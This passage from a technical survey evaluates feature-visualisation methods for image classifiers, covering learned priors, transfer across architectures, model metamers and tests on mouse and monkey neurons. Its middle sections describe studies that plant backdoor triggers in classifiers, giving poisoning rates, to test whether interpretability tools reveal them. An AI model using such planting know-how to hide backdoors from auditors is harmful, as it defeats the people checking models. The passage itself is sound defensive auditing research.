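Another result in the same paper shows that the prior does affect structure. Nguyen and colleagues compared four generators, each trained to reconstruct images from a different layer of CaffeNet. Generators using convolutional layers typically produced repeated fragments, while those using the later, fully connected layers produced coherent objects. The group suggests that each number in a convolutional layer's code describes a small part of the image, so the search has to adjust the parts separately, without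 determining how many robins the picture contains. The network being visualised stayed the same, so the choice of generator helped determine whether a whole object appeared. The two results are compatible, because a picture can reflect a unit's preference for intact or shuffled objects but seems to need a suitable prior to do so.

The group came closer to testing details when they compared similar classes. In both the synthetic pictures and the natural exemplars, bullfrogs had darker and rougher skin than tree frogs, and impalas had longer horns and yellower coats than hartebeests. Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable in both. This is encouraging, because the generator received no class label. But the comparison doesn't test the pictures against a known answer, since the network may distinguish the two antelopes by something other than their horns.

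### Whole objects, partial views and copied photographs

Some of the 2016 pictures showed a whole object in a typical pose, which Nguyen and colleagues call a *canonical* image. But pictures for dog breeds often showed patches of fur instead of a dog with four legs, and one school bus was off to the side. The method could have been at fault, or the pictures could have correctly shown what the units had learned. The group designed a second control to find out which.

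They took five classes whose pictures were not canonical and moved each class's canonical training images into a new class. They then used data augmentation, which makes altered copies of existing images, to bring each of these ten classes up to the usual size of about 1,300 images. A network trained on the resulting 1,005 classes had one unit for typical views of a school bus and another for all other school bus images.

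The units for the canonical classes produced canonical pictures, including a whole bus with wheels and windows, a standing Irish terrier and a tabby cat facing the viewer. The units for the remaining images produced partial, off-centre views like the earlier ones. The generator could evidently draw a whole bus when a unit had learned from whole buses, so the group concluded that the original pictures lacked whole objects because those units had learned from varied images. This explanation raises the wider problem of units with several preferred inputs.

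They supported this by counting the canonical images in the original training classes, for these five and for five whose pictures often were canonical.

| Class | Share of canonical training images | Pictures from the original network |
|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Not canonical |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Not canonical |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Not canonical |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Not canonical |
| Cup | 18% | Not canonical |
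| Joystick | 19% | Often canonical |
| Lipstick | 29% | Often canonical |
| Table lamp | 31% | Often canonical |
| Beacon | 39% | Often canonical |
| Brambling | 49% | Often canonical |

Eight of the ten classes fit the explanation well. Cup and joystick fit less well, because their shares of canonical images differ by only one percentage point but their pictures fall on opposite sides. The share therefore can't be the only thing that matters. The variety of the remaining images might also matter, since a class could have few typical views but still look much the same throughout. The group also chose these classes for how their pictures had turned out, so the table illustrates a tendency but doesn't measure how reliable it is.

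The retrained units also differ from the original ones. If the school bus class had about 1,300 images, 2% of them is about 26 photographs, which augmentation then multiplied roughly fiftyfold. Training a unit on such a narrow set, in a network that must separate typical views from other views of the same object, pushes it strongly towards responding to the whole bus. The experiment shows that the method can reveal a preference for the whole bus when that preference is strong, but it is less direct evidence that the original school bus unit had no such preference.

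The pictures might also have simply been copies of training photographs. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues searched for the closest training image of the same class for each of a sample of synthetic pictures. They measured closeness by the straight-line distance between pixel values, and again by the distance between activations in each of CaffeNet's eight layers. Comparing activations is useful because a copy shifted slightly to one side can be far from the original in pixel values but produce similar activations in the deeper layers.

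They found no evidence of copying. But a generator can learn what usually surrounds an object without storing any photograph of it, so the check does not resolve the main worry about learned priors.

### Planting an object the prior would not supply

In a more demanding control, researchers train the network to respond to a particular object. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did this with *trojans*, behaviours trained into a network so that a chosen trigger causes a wrong output. Their ResNet50 classifier learned, for instance, to label photographs containing a fork as "cicada", an insect. A generator trained on natural images would be unlikely to add a fork to a picture of a cicada, so a fork in a visualisation of the cicada unit almost certainly came from the network.

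The group planted twelve triggers and assigned each one a random target class. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, pasted somewhere in the image. Four were styles that redrew the whole image, such as in the texture of jellybeans. The last four were natural features (fork, apple, sandwich and donut). For these, the group changed only the labels of training photographs that already contained the object. The group altered about one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each natural feature, then trained the network for two more passes through the data. The network's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

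They also measured whether the network had learned the triggers. In the figures published in 2024, the patches and styles caused the intended error in 82% to 100% of cases, but the natural features did so in only 31% to 43%. The 2023 paper reported higher rates, with at least 40% for all natural features but one. It is therefore less certain that the network learned the fork trigger than the smiley face trigger, because most photographs containing a fork weren't classified as cicadas.

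Casper and colleagues compared nine ways of synthesising or finding images that reveal a trigger. Four use activation maximisation to visualise either the output unit of the target class or ten hidden units that contribute strongly to it. They adjust either the Fourier coefficients of the image or the weights of a small network that generates it. Most of the other methods search for a patch that, when pasted into other images, makes the classifier assign them to the target class. Two of these produce the patch with a trained image generator, so they use a learned prior. Another, SNAFUE, starts from such patches and searches for natural images that produce similar activations.

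One thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. For each trigger, participants looked at ten pictures and chose which of eight options they resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options had similar colours or meanings, to make the choice moderately hard.

People identified the right trigger 49% of the time with the best single method. The two generator methods, SNAFUE, and the output-unit pictures drawn by a small network did best. Fourier feature visualisation, the usual hand-designed method, was among the worst and did not convincingly succeed. Pictures of hidden units helped less than pictures of the output unit, probably because several hidden units together carry the trigger and each also responds to other things. No method reliably revealed the styles. The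 group that saw all nine methods did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin.

A score well above 12.5% is good but not conclusive evidence that the picture contains information about the trigger. People who must choose an option will choose one even when the pictures are useless. Casper and colleagues suspect this happened with one method, TABOR, whose pictures were essentially noise but may have resembled the right answer slightly more than the wrong ones. Testing more people doesn't remove this problem, because all 100 participants in a group saw the same pictures. Testing more triggers would help, as the benchmark had only twelve.

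A low score is even harder to interpret. The cicada unit still responds to cicadas, so a picture with a cicada and no fork could come entirely from the unit and be accurate but incomplete. But the two methods of visualising output units were applied to the same units of the same network, and one did much better than the other, so the Fourier method itself must have caused at least some of its failures.

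The benchmark may also be easier than finding real faults, because planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong association. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this and are unsure how much a failure on their benchmark should count against a method.

A public competition followed. It ended in March 2024, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that a team led by Yun beat the 49% record with an improved version of one of the generator methods. Entrants also tried to guess four natural-feature triggers that the organisers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

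| Entry | How it looks for the trigger | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Fine-tunes an image generator to draw patches | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Ranks words by the network's sensitivity to them, with no picture | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | Optimises a patch, describes it with CLIP and redraws it with a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Optimises pixels with a very weak prior | 3 of 4 |
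| SNAFUE | Selects natural images | 1 of 4 |

The entrants made these guesses themselves and could use any means they liked, so the table shows what experts can find out with each method. An ordinary user might find out less. RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs also compare the altered network with a clean one, which somebody inspecting an unfamiliar network may not have.

The competition report gives some support to the view that poor coverage explains part of the failures. The Prototype Generation team found that maximising a class's score tended to hide the planted trigger behind the class's stronger natural features. This tendency was still visible after they replaced that objective with one based on the direction of the activations. Across the two rounds, several methods had helped people find all the patches and natural features, but the styles remained hard to find. Casper and colleagues say that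 styles may be very hard to visualise or too hard for ordinary participants to recognise, and their results can't distinguish these explanations.

Researchers still refer to the benchmark, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites both papers. There doesn't seem to have been a later round with new results.

### Small differences between networks

The networks of 2016 differed obviously from ordinary ones because half their classes contained altered images. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether visualisations also reveal smaller differences. It compared 24 ResNet50 networks with known abnormalities to 12 normal ones, which differed from each other only in their random starting point.

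One of the methods they tested, *Caricatures*, is a form of feature visualisation for a whole layer. It takes a natural image $x$, records the layer's activations $f_\ell(x)$, and synthesises an image $x'$ that maximises the product $\langle f_\ell(x'), f_\ell(x)\rangle$. This favours images that produce strong activations in the same pattern. To decide whether a picture $z$ from a suspect network looked abnormal, they compared it with the pictures $z_1, \dots, z_n$ that the normal networks gave for the same image:

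$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

Here $d$ is a distance that approximates how different two images look to people. The numerator is the average distance from the suspect picture to the normal ones, and the denominator is the average distance among the normal ones. A value well above 1 means the suspect picture differs from the normal ones by more than the ordinary variation between training runs. A method "detects" a network if the network's average score over 50 images is higher than that of every normal network.

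Caricatures detected all ten networks with drastic changes, such as training on very noisy images, and all six with a planted backdoor (trojan). But they detected only one of four networks trained with the class number printed in the corner of some images, and none of the four trained with blurred faces or with one class missing. The backdoor result came from averaging over seven layers, two of which detected none of the six networks when used alone.

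Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy. Normal networks that differ only in their starting point are very alike, so almost any real change should stand out. They infer that passing the test shows little, while failing it is strong evidence that a method is insensitive. I think failure is weaker evidence for networks trained without one class, because they also suggest that removing a class hardly changes what the network learns, in which case nearly identical pictures would be correct.

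A detected difference may also be the wrong one, so the pair checked whether the score rose on the particular images that a network handled abnormally. Caricatures mostly did little better than chance at telling images with a printed class number from ordinary images, whichever layer they used.

### Can anyone separate a learned prior from the unit?

Fel and colleagues argue that with a learned prior it is "impossible to disentangle" the network's contribution from the generator's. Görgün and colleagues made a milder objection in 2025, saying it is unclear which parts of such a picture come from the network. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, say their pictures closely reflect what the units have learned.

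The objection holds for a single picture, but "impossible" is too strong. An experimenter can separate the generator's contribution from the unit's by holding the generator fixed and changing the unit. Experiments on the 2016 networks did this for layout, colour and sharpness. Tests with planted triggers extend the result to particular objects, and methods with a trained generator were among the best at revealing those triggers. These experiments don't justify claims about untested details, such as the grass under the lawn mower.

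The same objection applies to methods without a generator. Blurring an image weakens its high frequencies, but MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues, holds every frequency at its average strength in natural images. Its pictures for the 2016 network with blurred classes would therefore have the usual amount of fine detail, so it should fail a test that the learned generator largely passed. Someone could recalculate the averages from blurred photographs, but the blur would then come from the prior.

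Testing VITAL requires similar care because the method matches the activations of reference images. If the references for a shuffled class are also shuffled, a shuffled picture is weak evidence about the unit. A fairer test would use the same ordinary references for the altered and unaltered networks and check whether the pictures still differ.

The strength of the prior also didn't determine how well the competition entries did. Prototype Generation has a very weak prior and FEUD has a strong one, since it redraws its results with a diffusion model, yet each found three of the four secret triggers. Four triggers are too few to rank the methods, but the result gives no reason to reject every strong prior in advance.

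### How to build a control for a new method

The planted feature should be one that the prior is unlikely to add to that class, and pairing features with classes at random is a simple way to ensure this. Planting a local object as well as a global property such as blur is worthwhile, because a method that reveals blur may not reveal objects. The experimenter also needs several ordinary networks trained from different starting points, because otherwise normal variation between training runs could look like an effect of the planted feature.

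Before making any visualisations, the experimenter should add the feature to natural images and measure how much the unit's activation rises. If it hardly rises, the network hasn't learned the feature, so the feature's absence from a visualisation isn't evidence that the visualisation is unfaithful. For hidden units, the experimenter also needs this measurement to choose which unit to visualise, since the training labels only fix the meaning of the output units. Casper and colleagues chose hidden units by their influence on the target class, which doesn't guarantee that any of them responded to the trigger.

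The method should then run on the altered and ordinary networks with the same settings, chosen in advance. Adjusting the settings until the fork appears would use knowledge that nobody has about a real unit. People who don't know which network a picture came from can try to name the feature or pick it from a list, and they should do the same for pictures from the ordinary networks. Suppose 40% of people pick "fork" for the altered cicada unit, but 30% also pick it for the ordinary one. The method has then added ten percentage points, and comparing 40% with a guessing rate of 12.5% would greatly exaggerate its success. An automatic distance like Denain and Steinhardt's can screen many more units, but people still have to check that the pictures changed in the right way.

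The test should also include a unit for which the prior ought to fail because the unit has learned something the prior can't draw. For MACO, this could be a unit trained on blurred images. For the 2016 generator, it could be a unit trained to recognise particular faces, which that generator drew badly. The experimenter can confirm this limitation beforehand by giving the generator the code of a real face and inspecting the reconstruction.

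If the method fails to show the known feature, a poor picture is acceptable, especially if it also activates the unit much less than natural exemplars do, because users would then have some warning. A clean, attractive picture of something else would be far more worrying, because it would show that the method can produce a convincing picture without finding what the unit responds to. A user looking at an unknown unit couldn't tell such a picture from a faithful one.

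## Transfer to new datasets and architectures

Researchers usually develop a visualisation method on one or two networks, and other people then use it on different ones. Papers use "transfer" for two separate tests of how well this generalises. In the first, experimenters use a prior developed on one network to visualise the units of another and check whether the pictures are still recognisable. In the second, they synthesise an image for a unit in one network and measure whether it also activates the matching unit in another.

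The two tests can give different results. A method might produce clear pictures for every network, while each picture activates only the unit it came from. The first test mainly shows whether a method is usable on a new network. The second shows how much two networks have in common, and a good result is easy to mistake for evidence of faithfulness.

### An ImageNet prior on scenes and actions

The 2016 generator was trained on ImageNet photographs and CaffeNet's activations, so a new network can differ from that setup in training data, architecture or both.

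Nguyen and colleagues first changed the dataset. They used an AlexNet that had learned to recognise 205 kinds of place from the 2.5 million images of the MIT Places collection, with 50.1% accuracy. Its architecture is nearly the same as CaffeNet's. The generator produced recognisable scenes for its output units. Most ImageNet photographs centre on an object, so the generator was probably less likely to produce a whole scene by itself than an object. A recognisable scene is therefore better evidence that the content came from the unit than a recognisable object would be for an ImageNet unit, but only slightly, because ImageNet photographs also contain plenty of scenery behind their objects.

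The generator produced decent but less sharp pictures for a network that sorts videos into 101 human actions. The network was trained on 13,320 videos and processes each frame with a heavily modified version of CaffeNet. The group suggested that the architecture was too different or that images of people doing things were too unlike ImageNet's objects. Both had changed at once, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. Testing the generator on an unmodified CaffeNet trained on the same video frames would have shown this.

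The work on the video network also gives a good example of how to follow up a visualisation with an experiment on natural input. The group synthesised 160-frame videos for the network's output units and noticed that the frames didn't flow smoothly into each other. This suggested that the network's classifications didn't depend on the order of frames. To test this, they shuffled the frames of a real video and found that its classification hardly changed.

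### Networks with too little training or too little data

A generator made from a well-trained network might fail on poorly trained ones. The group tested this with networks trained on 10%, 25% and all of ImageNet, and the pictures became more recognisable as the amount of training data grew.

| Share of ImageNet used | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 20.2% |
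| 25% | 100% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 79.5% | 57.4% |

The two networks trained on less data overfitted, fitting their training images perfectly but doing badly on new ones. All three networks received the same number of training updates, so shorter training can't explain the worse pictures. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the prior isn't too specific to a well-trained network, since even the 10% network produced recognisable pictures. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't show why the pictures got worse. The units may have learned poorer features, or the generator may have suited them less well.

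They also visualised one network every 10,000 training steps. Early in training, the pictures for the "swimming trunks" unit showed people against a blue ocean, but by around 300,000 steps they showed the garment itself. The same generator produced both, so it doesn't put an ocean behind swimming trunks regardless of the unit. This addresses the worry about the grass under the lawn mower more directly than the altered-image networks did, because the context of one object changed. But this is only one class, and the group judged it by eye. They could have confirmed the result by showing the early network photographs of people in swimming trunks indoors and measuring how far the activation fell.

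### Hidden units and human labels

Units in the intermediate layers are a harder test for this prior because many respond to small patterns or parts of objects, whereas the generator learned to generate full-sized photographs.

The group visualised hidden units in all layers of a CaffeNet and compared the pictures with those from their earlier method, which used a total-variation penalty and started the search from an average of real images. The two methods often agreed about what a unit detects, except on faces, which the generator usually handles poorly. Because the methods have different priors, their agreement makes it less likely that the content is an artefact of either prior. The methods aren't fully independent, though, because both draw on real images.

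A better comparison used the scene network. In an earlier study, Bolei Zhou and colleagues had worked out what its hidden units respond to by using natural images instead of synthesised ones. They slid a small patch across each image, recorded where it lowered a unit's activation, and cut out that region. People then looked at each unit's regions and wrote a label for what the regions had in common.

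Nguyen and colleagues synthesised pictures for units in the fifth layer of the same network and found that the pictures led to the same conclusions as the labels. This is probably the best evidence in the 2016 paper that pictures of hidden units are faithful, because the labels describe what activates each unit on natural images and were produced without the generator. But the researchers made the comparison themselves, knowing which label belonged to which picture, and a broad label can fit many pictures. A stricter test would be to give people the pictures and labels in random order and count how many they match correctly.

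One unit's label referred to television screens, but its synthetic pictures also showed people on the screens. The group counts this as additional information about the unit. It might be, but screens in photographs often have people on them, and a generator could easily have learned that. Comparing the unit's activation on photographs of blank screens and of screens showing people would settle the question.

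### Why the pictures got worse on GoogLeNet and ResNet

To test a change of architecture alone, the group used the CaffeNet generator to visualise GoogLeNet and a deeper, 50-layer ResNet, both also trained on ImageNet. ResNet's skip connections carry activations past some layers. The pictures were best for CaffeNet, worse for GoogLeNet and worst for ResNet. Both newer networks are more accurate than CaffeNet, so the link between accuracy and picture quality that held for the CaffeNets doesn't extend to other architectures.

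Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator suits networks similar to CaffeNet. If ResNet relies on details that CaffeNet's activations discard, a generator trained on those activations may be unable to draw them. They also mention that the gradient may deteriorate as it passes back through many layers, so the search ends with a poor image. Skip connections help gradients pass through deep networks during training, which makes this explanation slightly less likely for ResNet. ResNet's units may also have learned different features from CaffeNet's. If a unit responds more to patches of texture than to whole objects, a faithful picture of it should look less like an object, and the decline would not be a fault of the method.

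An experiment could separate these explanations by making a second generator from ResNet's own activations and using both generators on both networks. It should also repeat the search without gradients. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, evaluated a method that can do this. It searches a generator's codes with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the codes that score best, so it needs only the unit's activation for each image. The explanations predict different outcomes:

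| Cause of the decline | Effect of using ResNet's own generator | Effect of searching without gradients | Activation of the original ResNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched prior | ResNet's pictures improve | Little change | Below natural exemplars |
| Poor gradients | Little change | ResNet's pictures improve | Below natural exemplars |
| Different learned features | Little change | Little change | Similar to natural exemplars |

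Using both generators on CaffeNet as well is important because the new one might be worse overall. The best 2016 results used a generator made from a fully connected layer, and ResNet has no hidden layer of that kind. If the prior is the problem, each generator should do better on the network it was made from. The causes could also act together, which would give mixed results.

A quicker check, which doesn't require a new generator, is to encode a natural exemplar of a ResNet unit with CaffeNet, reconstruct it with the generator, and measure the unit's activation on the reconstruction. If the activation falls sharply, the generator has lost something that the unit responds to. The test is one-sided, because even after a sharp fall, a different code might still produce a better image.

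### Convolutional networks and transformers since 2016

Nguyen and colleagues described finding a prior that works equally well on different architectures as an important open problem, partly because comparing networks requires one. Hand-designed priors have a similar problem. Fel and colleagues used the Fourier method of 2017 to visualise the 1,000 class units of a vision transformer, making ten pictures for each class, and measured the average strength of each frequency. The pictures contained far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs do, which the group did not see with older networks such as VGG. They suggest that boosting the low frequencies, which was enough to suppress speckle in those older networks, does not work in very deep ones.

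MACO fixes the strength of each frequency in advance, so it can use the same prior for any image network without learning from another network's activations. It produced usable pictures for two transformers and a modern ResNet. Fixing the strengths limits the excess of high frequencies but doesn't explain it. The search might add high frequencies because the gradient is noisy, or because the units really do respond to them, in which case MACO hides a real property of the network.

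Fel and colleagues say that the Fourier method fails on modern architectures however many random transformations one adds. Zhu and Cangelosi's 2025 results suggest that this is too strong. They used the same Fourier method, with 1,000 steps, on three convolutional networks (MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2) and the transformer ViT-B/16. The largest network has about twenty times as many parameters as the smallest. In all four, the "ladybug" unit gave red and black spots, the "monarch butterfly" unit gave orange and black wings, and the "pineapple" unit gave yellow-green clusters. The two papers may have different standards for success, since a picture can show the right colours and still be far from clear.

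The pictures of these things also differed between the four networks. MobileNet's repeated small motifs, while the transformer's were abstract and diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to MobileNet's reliance on local features and to attention, which lets a transformer combine information from the whole image. That is plausible, but the transformer's pictures would also be diffuse if the visualisation method suited transformers less well. One could train both kinds of network to respond to the same planted object, as in the trojan experiments, and see whether the object looks diffuse only in the transformer's pictures.

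Visualisations of MobileNet's hidden channels showed edges and fine textures in the early layers, honeycombs and grids in the middle layers, and fur, eyes and flower-like shapes in the later layers. In the transformer, they progressed from dots and stripes to larger, more organised patterns over the first five layers. This matches what most researchers would expect, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody checked these pictures against labels from natural images as the 2016 study did.

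VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, also avoids a mismatched generator, because its targets come from the network under study.

### Testing one network's pictures on another

Fel and colleagues introduced a *transferability score* for the second kind of transfer. They made a picture for each of 500 ImageNet classes from a source network and gave these pictures to six other classifiers. The score is the accuracy of each classifier on the pictures. If $x_c^*$ is the picture for class $c$ and $f_k$ is the other classifier's output for class $k$, then accuracy in its usual sense is

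$$T = \frac{1}{500} \sum_{c} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_k f_k(x_c^*) = c\right]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the classifier ranks the intended class first and 0 otherwise. The table gives the scores in per cent for MACO and then for the Fourier method. The last row is the plain average of the rows above it.

| Classifier | Pictures from FlexiViT | Pictures from ViT | Pictures from ResNetV2 |
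|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68 / 38 | 48 / 37 | 93 / 36 |
| VGG16 | 64 / 30 | 50 / 30 | 90 / 20 |
| Xception | 85 / 61 | 73 / 62 | 97 / 64 |
| EfficientNet | 88 / 25 | 63 / 25 | 82 / 21 |
| Tiny ConvNeXt | 96 / 52 | 84 / 55 | 93 / 60 |
| DenseNet | 84 / 32 | 66 / 31 | 93 / 25 |
| Average | 81 / 40 | 64 / 40 | 91 / 38 |

MACO does best in all eighteen comparisons, usually by a wide margin. Its pictures transfer best from ResNetV2, but all six classifiers are convolutional networks, as ResNetV2 is, while the other two source models are transformers. Adding transformer classifiers would show whether pictures transfer better between models of the same family. Results also vary widely by classifier. Xception recognises more than 60% of the Fourier pictures from every source, while EfficientNet never recognises more than 25%.

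These scores are hard to reconcile with some later results. When Görgün and colleagues compared methods, ResNet50 correctly classified fewer than a third of the pictures MACO had generated from it. It would be odd if other networks generally recognised them far more often than ResNet50 did. The two groups used different versions of ResNet and probably different settings, so both results could be right, but a transferability score can't be treated as a fixed property of a method.

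The score also measures how the classes rank rather than how strongly the matching unit activates. A picture could activate that unit strongly and still fail because another class scored higher. Comparing the unit's activation on the picture with its activation on its natural exemplars would answer the original question more directly.

### What high transfer can and cannot show

A picture may transfer because two units have learned the same feature. Two networks trained to recognise ladybugs from the same photographs will probably both learn to use red and black spots, so a picture of such spots should activate both. Transfer is then evidence that the picture shows something real about the source unit, since an accidental pattern of pixels would be unlikely to affect a different network in the same way.

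The prior can also make a method transfer. Most image classifiers respond sensibly to images that resemble photographs, so a prior that makes pictures more natural should improve their scores on every classifier. The table contains some evidence of this. Both methods visualised the same units of ResNetV2, but the average score was 91% for one and 38% for the other, so the difference must come from the priors and the search.

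MACO's prior can't fully explain why its images transfer to other classifiers. It uses the same average frequency strengths for every class, so they contain no information that distinguishes one class from another. The content that lets other classifiers pick the right class out of 1,000 must come from the source network. This argument doesn't apply to a generator that already encodes what the classes look like. The pictures that Carnemolla and colleagues made from class names alone could do well on a transfer test without showing anything about a particular unit. Fel and colleagues were therefore right to leave learned priors out of their comparison.

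A visualisation may fail to transfer because it is faithful. For example, a faithful picture of the cicada unit from the trojan experiments might show a fork, which a network without the trojan should not classify as a cicada. An ordinary picture of an insect would transfer much better, but it would leave out the association with forks, which is what an auditor needs to know about. The same is true of any unit that has learned an unusual association from its training data. Finding such associations is an important use of visualisation, and choosing the method with the highest transferability could mean choosing the one most likely to miss them.

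A fairer test would first establish how much transfer to expect. The experimenter could run both networks on the same natural images and measure how closely the two units' activations agree. If they agree closely, a faithful picture should usually activate both units, and a picture that activates only one probably relies on something that hardly matters for natural images. Strong transfer between units that agree poorly would be a reason for suspicion. Hidden units need this comparison anyway, because they have no class labels to identify the matching unit in the second network, and some may have no match.

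### Images that only one network recognises

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied how much of what a network responds to is specific to that network. In research on perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A *model metamer* is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a particular photograph at some stage of a network's processing.

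To make each synthetic image, the group recorded a network's activations at one stage for a natural image, then changed white noise by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. The later stages receive the same input in both cases, so their activations and the network's decision match too. The group kept a synthetic image only if its activations matched the original's far better than two random training images' activations match each other, and the network assigned it to the same class as the original.

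This differs from activation maximisation because it matches a whole stage and doesn't push any unit to an extreme. The group also deliberately used no prior, because a prior would hide the differences they wanted to find.

About 20 people took part in each experiment and sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For ten networks trained in the usual ways, people's accuracy was lower on metamers from later stages and fell almost to chance for the latest. Many of these images looked like noise, although the networks recognised them as well as the original photographs. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results.

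Feather and colleagues then gave each network's metamers to the other networks. The 28 other vision networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50. The group infers that each network has *idiosyncratic invariances*, meaning it ignores certain changes to an image that other networks and people do not.

These results show that a picture can fail to transfer even if it is related to its unit and the search kept the unit's activation at natural levels. A metamer is derived entirely from one network and a photograph whose activations in that network it matches, but another network doesn't recognise it. Failure to transfer also doesn't make a picture a good explanation, any more than a fooling image is one.

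Across 219 stages of the vision networks, how well other networks recognised the metamers correlated strongly with how well people recognised them. A transferability score is therefore probably a decent substitute for asking people whether a picture is recognisable. It is more a test of appearance than of faithfulness.

Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images with small alterations designed to fool it, made metamers easier for people to recognise. So did a penalty on total variation, like the ones in feature visualisation, combined with a limit on pixel values. The penalty helped less than adversarial training, and neither made late-stage metamers as recognisable as photographs. Adversarial training changes the network, and metamers from networks trained this way also transferred better, so Feather and colleagues conclude that it removes some of the idiosyncratic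 invariances. The penalty only changes which images the search finds, so it makes the metamers more recognisable but leaves the network as idiosyncratic as before.

### Showing synthesised images to real neurons

Neuroscientists have run a particularly demanding version of the transfer test. They fit an artificial network to a neuron's responses, synthesise an image that strongly activates the corresponding artificial unit, and show the image to the animal. If the image only exploits a quirk of the artificial network, there is no reason to expect the real neuron to respond.

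Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, tested synthesised images on real neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They showed 5,100 natural images to each of five awake mice while recording from more than 2,000 neurons in each. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. For 150 neurons per mouse, they used activation maximisation with a regulariser to synthesise the image that the network predicted would excite each neuron most. On later days they showed the mice these images, all with the same average brightness and contrast, and recorded from the same neurons.

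They compared each synthetic image with several alternatives. One was the image that should excite the neuron most according to a purely linear model. Another was the best Gabor pattern, a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges and is the textbook description of what these neurons respond to most strongly. They also searched 5,000 new natural images for the patch that should excite the neuron most, and showed it both cropped to the size of the synthetic image and as part of the whole photograph.

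| Alternative image | Neurons | Responded more to the synthetic image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model's image | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural patch | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Whole photograph with that patch | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The synthetic images excited most neurons more than any alternative did. They were also specific, because each tended to excite its own neuron more than the other synthetic images did. Across all 750 neurons, the correlation between the artificial network's predictions and the neurons' responses to these images averaged 0.68. This is strong evidence that the images weren't just exploiting errors in the artificial network.

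Natural images came much closer than Gabor patterns to matching the effect of the synthetic images. Only 52 of the 150 neurons responded significantly more to the synthetic image than to the best natural patch, and a search through more than 5,000 images might have found better patches. The comparison with whole photographs is also less strict than it may seem, because the group chose each photograph for one patch, not for its overall effect. They had selected neurons with reliable responses that the models could predict reasonably well, so the results may not hold for other neurons. That selection is sensible in an experiment, but it resembles showing visualisations only for units where the method works.

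The best natural patches often looked strikingly like the synthetic images, which suggests that the features in those images also drive the neurons in ordinary scenes. The group judged the resemblance by eye, as with much of the evidence from artificial networks.

In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan and colleagues (2019) used an artificial network to synthesise images meant to put a whole population of recording sites in V4, an intermediate visual area, into a chosen state. They report an unprecedented degree of independent control over the sites, even when the sites responded to overlapping parts of the visual field, though the method is not yet perfect. Independent control is more convincing than a strong response at one site, because a high-contrast image might excite many sites at once, whereas exciting one site without its neighbour requires features that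 distinguish between them.

Other experiments don't use a model of the neuron. In 2019, Ponce and colleagues showed macaque monkeys sets of images produced by a generator, and a genetic algorithm used the measured neural responses to choose each new set. This produced strong stimuli for neurons in the macaque visual cortex. Xiao and Kreiman later evaluated the method on artificial units. The method builds each image from the neuron's own responses, so it tests whether a prior works on a new system, not whether a finished image transfers.

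The prior in this line of work is closely related to the one from 2016. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021), a later study with monkeys, its generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet images from the same layer of CaffeNet. A brain differs from CaffeNet much more than ResNet does, so the generator's success with brains weakens the idea that it only works for networks similar to CaffeNet. It doesn't refute that idea, because a stimulus can activate a neuron strongly without being the best stimulus or a clear picture. The study also notes that many of the generator's codes produce curves, spots and textures that don't resemble any particular object, so this prior is less restrictive than its most attractive pictures suggest.

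A strong measured response shows that an image activates the neuron, but not which part of the image is responsible or which other images would activate it. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) reports that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no related meaning. One neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. A synthetic image could excite that neuron more than any photograph, yet someone looking at it might be unable to guess two of those three objects.

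Repeating the search from different starting points doesn't necessarily reveal such variety. Walker and colleagues got much the same image from different starting points and took this as a sign that the neurons they had selected had few obvious invariances. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) used the same kind of closed loop to look for invariances directly and found them in this area. Neurons that receive a connection tended to be more invariant than the neurons that send it.

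## Asking people which image activates the neuron more

The most direct way to test whether a picture predicts a unit's responses to ordinary images is to ask people to predict those responses from the picture. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* for units in a network's intermediate layers, by their account for the first time. They tested pictures made with the 2017 Fourier method and included natural exemplars only as a simple baseline. To their surprise, people predicted better from the exemplars.

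### One trial of the task

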